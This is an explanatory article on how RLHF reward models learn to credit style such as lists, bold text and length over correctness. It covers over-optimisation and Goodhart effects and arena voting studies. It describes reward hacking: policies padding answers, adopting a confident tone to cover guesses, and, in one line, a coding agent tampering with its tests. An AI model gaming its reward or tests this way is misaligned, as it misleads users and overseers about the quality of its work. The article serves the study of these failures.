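# Reward models that favour style over correctness, and how training exploits them

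## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers fit it to records of people choosing between answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes it as one of several stages in training a modern language model. Reward models often give higher scores for an answer's style (such as its length, bold text or confident tone) when they should be scoring its content. A chatbot trained heavily on such scores can adopt more of that style without becoming more accurate.

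A scoring program might have to rank two answers to the question of how many days February had in 1900. One reads: "28. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, and 400 does not divide 1900." The other, which is wrong, opens with the heading "**Quick answer** 📅", gives a bulleted list with a ✅ next to the remark that 4 divides 1900, and ends with "**29 days!** 🎉". To rank them correctly, the program would need the century rule, the number 28, or some way of working one of them out. But if people had mostly chosen answers with more emojis and bold words, it could rank the wrong answer first just by counting them.

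A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may well have learned the century rule, but it is then trained only to predict which answer people picked.

### From choices to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that the field treats as standard. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team started with GPT-3, which could only continue a text, and hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. After training on these, GPT-3 answered questions instead of continuing them. This model was the starting policy, where "policy" means the language model that is being trained and writes the answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of a larger set of prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with two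 answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the contractor preferred. The team trained a reward model on these pairs. Finally, the policy answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. This step uses no human labels, so any errors in the reward model directly affect the policy's training.

A language model can also act as a judge, by being instructed to name the better of two answers. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert notes that model judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, but are easier to set up.

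Human labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models matched the choices of people outside their training group about 70% of the time. The training labels also reflected more than accuracy, because the team put helpfulness to the user first when collecting them. It asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only for the final evaluation.

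To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives the decorated February answer a score of 2.0 and the plain one 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would pick the decorated answer. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

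Training then adjusts the reward model to lower this loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the contractor chose the decorated answer, the loss on the pair is −log 0.82, or 0.20, and the scores change only a little. If the contractor chose the plain one, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70, and training pushes the scores about four and a half times as hard in the other direction. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness can affect the loss only through the contractor's choice.

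Reward models do learn a good deal about content from comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fitted reward models to comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, so that the wrong person did the thing described. Their larger reward model scored the original above the swapped version 97.2% of the time, which it could not have done by counting words or emojis.

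### Training against the score

Once the score exists, developers want answers that score higher, and they also want to know how far the policy has moved to get them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an answer from the trained policy, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and take the natural logarithm. The average of this over many answers is the KL divergence, in units called nats, and it is zero when the two policies behave identically. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of the same quantity from the score:

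reward = r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the trained policy, π₀ the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that training has made 20 times as likely costs 3β, since log 20 is about 3.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. In the set-up that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the answers in the preference pairs come from the starting policy, so the reward model is extrapolating when it scores text unlike them. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports an extreme case. In early training runs, the policy soon produced empty lines, random characters and broken word endings, and the KL divergence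 rose sharply along with the rewards.

The KL penalty for adding padding or emojis depends on how improbable the change is under the starting policy, regardless of its effect on the reader. If the starting policy already puts bold headings in 40% of its answers, raising that to 90% and changing nothing else adds only about 0.55 nats of KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the general point that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while keeping KL divergence small.

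Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it doesn't change the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. The jump in bold headings described above therefore requires less KL divergence than picking the best of four. Researchers find the method convenient because they can control how strongly it optimises for the score by changing n.

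Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm in the InstructGPT recipe. The policy generates a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. PPO compares each score with an estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt, then makes the words in answers that score above the estimate more likely and the words in those that score below it less likely. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which is separate from the penalty that ties it to the starting policy. The reward model gives one score for the whole answer, so the score doesn't show whether it came from the facts or the formatting. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable effect, and they warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence.

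Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises the penalised reward given above gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to rearrange this relation to compute a score from any policy, namely β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, as happens in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss can train the policy directly on preference pairs. It still includes the KL penalty, through π₀, and any bias towards style in the labels.

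### Style and correctness

A style feature is a property of presentation, such as bold text, lists, emojis or tone, that can change while the content stays the same. An answer is correct if it is true and fully answers the question. A reward model has a style bias if it scores answers with the same content higher or lower because of a style feature.

In ordinary preference data, good style and correctness tend to occur together. Lambert's lecture illustrates a preference pair with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The chosen one names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected one mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The chosen answer is both better informed and better written, and the label does not record which of these was the reason for the choice.

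Style deserves some credit. The textbook contrasts a brisk and a warm reply to somebody panicking about a presentation, and many people would be better served by the warm one. Lambert argues in *Lecture 9* that style has real value to users and is closely connected to the information it presents. This seems right, since a reader who finds a list easier to use than a paragraph has good reason to choose the list. Credit for a list becomes a problem when it outweighs an error, as it might with February 1900, or when the policy adds unhelpful lists to gain that credit.

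Length is harder to separate from content than bold type is, because it is difficult to add a hundred words without adding some content. The textbook compares an early model's one-sentence advice on sleeping better with a modern answer that uses headings and lists. The modern answer has more formatting, but it also contains more advice, including what to do when lying awake. Stiennon and colleagues found that their RLHF policy wrote longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of its advantage over a policy that had only imitated human-written ones. Whether that third counts as bias depends on how much a summary ought to cover, and they treat the right length as implicitly part of the task.

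In a narrower test in the same paper, labellers made small edits that improved existing summaries, and both the reward model and a separate group of people compared the versions. Across all the edits, people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. When the edit also made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The reward model therefore favoured longer summaries much more than people did.

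### When a rising score stops helping

Training raises the proxy reward, a score meant to represent the quality we want, which is called the true reward. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop bringing increases in the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the true reward to fall. The looser definition suits style better, because a policy that adds emojis without becoming more accurate may leave the true reward roughly flat. Stiennon and colleagues did see a fall. Their summaries improved at first, but under heavy enough training the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open whether over-optimisation also occurs with that method, but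 Aouad and colleagues cite later work that found the same rise and fall.

Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from his work on monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. For example, bold headings may well correlate with careful answers as long as nothing rewards the headings themselves.

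Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can still score highly on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures.

"Reward hacking" is the wider term, although some papers, including Aouad and colleagues', use the two interchangeably. It covers any case where a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. One example is a coding agent that tampers with the tests it is supposed to pass, which may not involve a reward model. For some questions, developers can replace the learned score with a verifiable reward, which a program called a checker gives only when it confirms that the answer is correct. For the February 1900 question, the checker gives the reward only if the final number is 28.

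## Theory: why a learned score credits style and why training amplifies it

Suppose a set of preference pairs contains many in which only one of the two answers has a bulleted list, and people chose that answer in 65.5% of them. The 65.5% is a published figure, and the other numbers in this running example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A reward model that could see only lists would give every answer with a list the same bonus, w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it would predict that the answer with the list wins with probability σ(w). The training loss is lowest when this prediction matches the observed rate:

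σ(w) = 0.655, so w = ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64

### Two explanations for the same choices

The list gets the same bonus, 0.64, under two different explanations of the readers' choices. They may have liked lists and been unable to tell which answers were correct. Or they may have ignored lists and always picked the correct answer, which had the list in 65.5% of the pairs because careful writers use more lists.

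To separate these explanations, a reward model needs pairs that compare a correct plain answer with a wrong answer containing a list, and it must be able to tell which answer is correct. Readers who like lists would pick the list in about 65.5% of those pairs, while readers who care only about correctness would never pick it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) calls the general requirement positivity: every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of appearing in the data. If every correct answer had a list and no wrong answer did, a bonus of 1 for lists, a bonus of 1 for correctness, or half a point for each would all predict the same choices.

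When two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, their effects can in principle be separated, but doing so takes many more examples. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between the two features multiplies the number of examples needed for a given precision by 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.95 therefore requires about ten times as many examples as uncorrelated features would, and 0.99 requires about fifty times as many.

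The learned score also depends on who chooses between the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the people who score answers have often written the prompts as well. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together could learn to credit jargon even in answers to people who can't follow it.

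More data from the same source won't necessarily help. A reward model that can't recognise correct answers would still give lists a bonus of 0.64 after a billion pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight under DPO, even with unlimited data. The feature may be more common in winning answers than in losing ones, or it may correlate with the features that do determine the preference and so help predict it. Both depend on the mix of pairs, and collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't change that mix.

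*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that if the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are conditionally independent, a Bradley–Terry fit scores an answer by the logarithm of how many times more common it is among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. If half of the preferred answers and 34.5% of the rejected ones have lists, a list scores ln(0.5/0.345) = 0.37 and its absence scores ln(0.5/0.655) = −0.27, so the difference is again 0.64.

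### Answers that labellers cannot check

Labellers can see at a glance whether an answer has a list, but they may need an hour to check a proof, or be unable to check it at all. Suppose that, in pairs where one answer is correct and the other wrong, they spot the error one time in ten and otherwise guess. They then prefer the correct answer in 10% + 45% = 55% of these pairs, so even a reward model that identified correct answers perfectly would give them a bonus of only ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If the bonuses for correctness and for having a list add up, a wrong answer with a list outscores a correct plain one by 0.44, and the model predicts that people will choose the wrong one 61% of the time.

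Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a general form for labels of this kind:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B)

The default covers whatever sways a choice regardless of the true difference, such as the answers' order or format. Attention is a multiplier that shrinks towards zero as the true difference gets harder to see. People may split evenly over two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that nobody noticed. In both cases, a standard Bradley–Terry fit gives the two answers similar rewards.

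According to Xing, the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better grows with 1/attention², so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels. Even with more labels, choices alone can't separate attention from the true difference between the answers, because the formula contains only their product. A good fit doesn't show that the default is harmless either. Xing notes that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a consistent preference for a familiar format, and the fitted reward then includes that preference.

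When readers compare some pairs of answers more closely than others, a learned score can rank a worse answer above a better one, even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. B and C share a layout, so readers can compare them line by line, and B wins 62% of the time. A is laid out differently, so readers compare it less closely, and it beats each of the others only 52% of the time. If every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. B averages 55% and A averages 52%, so the fit puts B first. Xing proves that this can happen and also examines human votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. The votes contained more circular inconsistency, which no single set of scores could reproduce, than sampling noise would explain.

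### Why the easy feature tends to come first

A reward model can detect a list from the same few characters on every prompt, but it may have to solve a new problem each time to tell whether an answer is correct.

The difference affects the earliest steps of training. When all the weights are zero, the loss pushes each one in proportion to how far its feature's win rate is from 50%, assuming that pairs differing in each feature are equally common. The push is 0.155 for lists and would be 0.05 for correctness if the reward model always identified the correct answer. If it does so in only 70% of pairs, the answer it identifies as correct wins 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45% = 52% of the time, and the push falls to 0.02. The weight on lists then initially grows about eight times as fast as the weight on correctness.

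Once the model has learned a bonus for lists, it also learns less about correctness from some pairs. The size of the update from each pair is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. If an answer with a list won because it was correct, that probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.345 when the list bonus reaches 0.64. The pair then increases the credit for correctness by about 30% less than it would have without the list.

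This argument treats the features as fixed inputs. A real reward model may detect correctness nearly as easily as it detects a list if it has already learned the answer to the question. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides some related evidence from agents that learn rewards from preferences. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and partial information about the situation could each make the learned reward worse. Optimising such a reward led the agents into situations unlike those in the training data, where they earned high learned rewards but low true ones. These findings are about the resulting reward and don't establish the order in which a model learns its features.

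### How training multiplies a small bonus

To find the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty, consider small changes to it. Take two answers, a and b, and move a sliver of probability from b to a. Per unit moved, the average score changes by r(a) − r(b), and the penalty changes by β times the difference between log(π(a)/π₀(a)) and log(π(b)/π₀(b)). At the optimum these two changes must be equal, or some further move would help. So r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer y, which rearranges to the relation that DPO relies on:

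π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Its consequence for a single feature is simple: a bonus of w multiplies the odds of that feature by e^(w/β).

Suppose the starting policy uses lists in 10% of its answers to a hard question and answers correctly 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the list bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list by e^6.4, or about 600, while the correctness bonus of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7. A bonus about three times as large therefore multiplies the odds by a factor about 80 times as large.

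| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a list | 10% | 17% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| Correct answers | 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 99.6% |

At β = 0.1, about 92% of answers have a list and are wrong. The policy has moved about 2.3 nats from its start, of which lists account for 2.2 and correctness for less than 0.1. If the reward for correctness had also been 0.64, about 86% of answers would have been correct. A verifiable reward would have given no credit for lists.

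Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically, and so do equally well on a ranking test, yet produce different policies.

Training doesn't have to reach this optimum. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on their measure of true reward as stopping training early, though they suspected this might depend on their settings.

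### What the example takes for granted

At β = 0.02, almost every answer is correct. In this simplified setting, training harder on a biased score eventually helps, because the share of answers with lists can't exceed 100%, while the small bonus for correctness keeps raising the share of correct answers. This result depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the reward model gives the bonus only to correct answers. Suppose instead that it can't distinguish them from convincing wrong answers, which make up 20% of the starting policy's output, compared with 1% for correct answers. Both kinds then earn 0.20. Exponential tilting never changes the ratio between answers with equal scores, so convincing wrong answers outnumber correct ones 20 to 1 at any value of β. The share of correct answers can never exceed 1 in 21, or 4.8%. This seems closer to what happens on questions that labellers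 can't check, since their choices favour whatever looks right.

The example also assumes that lists and correctness are independent in the starting policy. If two features tend to occur together, rewarding one makes the other more common too. For instance, if the policy uses bold text in 80% of its answers with lists and 20% of the rest, rewarding lists alone at β = 0.1 raises the share of answers with bold text from 26% to 79%. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing the reward for one style feature can shift the optimization pressure onto a correlated one.

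The example also adds the bonuses together, so a list is worth 0.64 on every prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think the effect of a prompt is rarely additive, and give the example of conciseness, which people want more in a summary than in creative writing. A reward model that learned one average bonus for lists, mostly from requests for instructions, would also apply it to an answer about how many days February has.

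Exponential tilting can only reweight answers that the starting policy might already give. If the correct answer starts with a probability of one in a million, multiplying its odds by 7 raises that to only about seven in a million, whereas the policy can add a list to almost any answer.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which selecting for a proxy can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur together.

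A regressional effect occurs whenever the proxy is the true reward plus some error. High-scoring answers will tend to be good, but they will also tend to have errors in their favour. If a reward model likes certain stock phrases that have nothing to do with quality, its top answers will owe part of their scores to those phrases. Gao and colleagues prove a formula for this. Let X be the true reward, Z an independent error, and x̂ the observed value of the proxy X + Z. If X and Z are both normally distributed, then

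E[X | X + Z = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula also holds approximately if Z isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds. If both averages are zero, the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 3, then the fraction is 1/4. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected true reward of 1, and one that scores 8 has an expected true reward of 2.

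The fraction is positive whenever the true reward varies. A higher proxy score therefore means a higher expected true reward, even if most of the increase in the score is error. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall in their experiments, so they concluded that some other effect, or an error that breaks the formula's assumptions, must have been involved.

If X and Z are not independent, true reward can fall as proxy reward rises. When their covariance is c, the fraction becomes (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also derives this expression for normal variables. If Var(X) = 1, Var(Z) = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so true reward falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of proxy reward. Style could have this effect if decoration took up room that an explanation needed.

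Extremal effects arise when optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the preference data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model scores longer answers higher without limit, although beyond some point extra length stops improving an answer. Exponential tilting could push a policy past that point. If answer lengths follow a normal distribution, a constant bonus per word raises the average length by the bonus times the variance, divided by β. With an average of 200 words, a standard deviation of 50 and a bonus of 0.002 per word, the average rises to 250 words at β = 0.1 and to 450 at β = 0.02, which is five standard deviations above the original average. Gao and colleagues think that extremal effects caused most of the fall in their experiments. They had also seen optimised policies write very long answers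 when people would have preferred short ones.

In a causal effect, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy doesn't improve the goal. Gao and colleagues suggest that informativeness might make answers both longer and better. A reward model would then learn to credit length, and the policy would learn to write longer answers that are no more informative. The example of careful writers who use lists is similar. Lists went with correct answers across many writers, but training involves only one writer, the policy. If its answers with lists are correct no more often than its plain ones, favouring lists won't improve accuracy. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this causal only if somebody intervened on the feature. They treat selection within one fixed writer as closer to an extremal effect, because the relationship in the original data no longer holds for that writer.

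Adversarial effects involve another agent that responds to the proxy. For example, a policy might work out that the reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone and adopt that tone to cover a guess. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them. Manheim and Garrabrant's category is broader and includes any agent whose incentives depend on the metric. They illustrate it with the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. By that definition, a policy that pads its answers because training rewards padding might already count, even if it has no plan to deceive.

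### When a KL penalty protects

How badly optimisation goes wrong also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as the error grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

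Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this to RLHF. They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some other policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as you like. Such a policy makes extremely high-scoring answers slightly less rare. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising that to one answer in a hundred adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were e^(−t), the same gain would require about 10 nats however high the threshold.

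If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can barely change its average. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward but is no better than it was at the start, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They show that such policies exist but not that training would find them, and they note that a bounded or light-tailed score would prevent the problem.

Conversely, if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit, so training with the penalty can still give good results from an imperfect score.

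To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model, which suggests light tails. Its scores on random strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for high-scoring strings. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible string, so this doesn't rule out rare, extreme scores.

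Ordinary style features are unlikely to produce heavy tails, because an answer gets the bonus for having a list only once. The penalty still fails to prevent lists in the running example, because lists are already common enough that using them almost every time increases it by only 2.2 nats.

Light tails also guarantee nothing if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with errors that happen to raise their scores, so the expected true reward levels off however strongly one selects for score. They think some dependence of this kind probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though the open reward models looked light-tailed.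 Another possibility they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse cases where the error in the proxy score depends on the true reward. When the true reward and the error are both normally distributed and the true reward varies more, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps improving the true reward, even as the correlation between proxy score and true reward among the selected answers falls to zero. They call this benign. In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest, as might happen if the answers with the least substance had the most stylistic decoration. Selecting for a high enough proxy score then drives the true reward towards its minimum. Unexpectedly, a somewhat lighter tail makes the true reward fall faster in this example, because an error of a given size then implies an even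 lower true reward.

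## Statistical studies of what people vote for

Some of a reward model's style bias may come directly from the people whose choices it learns from. To estimate how much, researchers use votes from arenas, websites where visitors compare chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known one. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot rather than for each answer.

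The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Voting requires no account, and schools and universities use the site widely. The voters are volunteers, and nobody checks whether the answers they prefer are correct.

### How style control works

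A chatbot that gives accurate but terse answers could lose votes to a less accurate one that writes long, well-formatted answers. In 2024 LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for this called style control. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here β is a chatbot's score, each Δ is the difference between A's answer and B's on one style feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates the βs and γs together from the votes. If two chatbots have the same β and A's answer is longer, a positive γ for length raises A's predicted chance of winning. Ranking the chatbots by β compares them with the measured style features held equal.

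LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) compared answers on length and on the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for more when the answers are short. The result is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. It then rescaled these results to make the features' weights comparable.

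Length received a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two chatbots were otherwise equal, an advantage of one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference between two answers) in length would give one of them 56% of the votes, and the same advantage in bold text would give it 50.5%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111 and the weight on bold text to 0.056. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so these weights then included some of the effect of length.

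The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### Votes on the French arena

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a similar regression to 137,113 French-language votes between 116 chatbots on Compar:IA. They dropped ties and measured only the text that the visitor could see when voting, since 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for each extra standard deviation of a feature. All three columns control for which chatbot wrote each answer.

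| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

These effects are modest on any one vote. Between evenly matched chatbots, 19.0% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and 3.5% higher odds raise it to 51%.

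Except for code blocks, the estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with many headers usually has bold text too, so a regression that includes only headers attributes the effect of both to headers. The last column uses the 127,092 votes that had every language measure, and it limits the influence of extreme differences. On those same votes, the estimate for bold text was +20.4% before the researchers added length and language, so the change of sample doesn't explain the fall to +11.0%.

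In the full regression, greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning a vote. Varied vocabulary had a larger association than any formatting feature, at 16.8%. The researchers measured it as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, so it is almost unrelated to an answer's total length. It is unclear whether this should count as style, because an answer that uses precise technical terms would also score well. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling it richness for that reason.

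Length was much more strongly associated with votes among shorter answers. Below the median of 691 tokens, an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning the vote, compared with 6.3% above it. This pattern would arise if readers wanted a complete answer and cared little about length once they had one.

Many votes also came from conversations with only one prompt, where bold text mattered much more. In the regression with formatting alone, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning a vote after one prompt and 7.4% higher odds after several. The association between vocabulary and votes barely changed. Visitors may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a chatbot's work, but they also choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or may have read more carefully from the start.

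### What a reward model could learn from these votes

The regression controls for some chatbots being better than others. A reward model has no such control, because its input doesn't include which chatbot wrote an answer. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the chatbots' own scores from the full regression, the estimate for bold text rose from +11.0% to +29.1%. Much of the raw association therefore comes from popular chatbots that happen to use more bold text. A reward model that can't detect what else makes those chatbots popular could learn to reward bold text instead.

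A preference that decides only a few votes in a hundred could still change a policy's style considerably, and the difference between these two figures becomes large in training. Suppose a reward model learned exactly one of them, and a policy reached the optimum described earlier with β = 0.1. If two answers had the same content but one had an extra standard deviation of bold text, training would multiply the odds of the bolder answer over the plainer one by 1.11¹⁰, or nearly 3, with the smaller figure and by about 13 with the larger.

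### Do adjusted rankings measure ability better?

Style control with all the formatting, length and language measures moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the voters' ranking of chatbots with seven benchmarks that involve no voters. Adjusting the ranking for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. The correlations should have risen if attractive formatting had been hiding differences in ability. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one scale and covered 38 of the chatbots. Its rank correlation with the voters' ranking was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

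None of these changes was statistically clear, and some of the comparisons used as few as ten chatbots. The Epoch index also had no matching entry for GPT-5.3, so it couldn't be used to check one of the largest moves. The comparisons could have missed a small improvement. Still, the results don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is the true one.

One reason the adjustment might fail to help is that more capable chatbots may also format more. Across the French arena, a chatbot's average use of formatting correlated with its unadjusted rating at 0.60. If developers who are good at training also teach their chatbots to lay out answers clearly, removing the credit for layout also removes some of the credit for ability. The benchmarks are also a limited standard, because they mostly test difficult science, mathematics and programming, while visitors to Compar:IA also ask for advice and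 help with writing.

Agreement with the overall ranking on LMArena (the later name for Chatbot Arena) rose slightly after the formatting adjustment, from 0.792 to 0.800. This change could also be due to chance. LMArena measures preferences too, so agreement with it can't show which ranking is closer to ability.

### What people say they want

Votes show which answers people chose, but not what they care about in an answer. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, has data on both. Its participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them, from 0 to 100. They then held several conversations, in which up to four chatbots answered the same opening prompt, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

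Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers from 1,396 participants. Helpfulness and factual accuracy came near the top of people's stated priorities, with averages of 89.6 and 88.7. The survey had no questions about length or formatting.

Length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, after controlling for the chatbot and the order of answers on screen, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more rating points. Similarity in meaning to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. Refusals and reminders that the writer was an AI were associated with 2.14 fewer points. For comparison, the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

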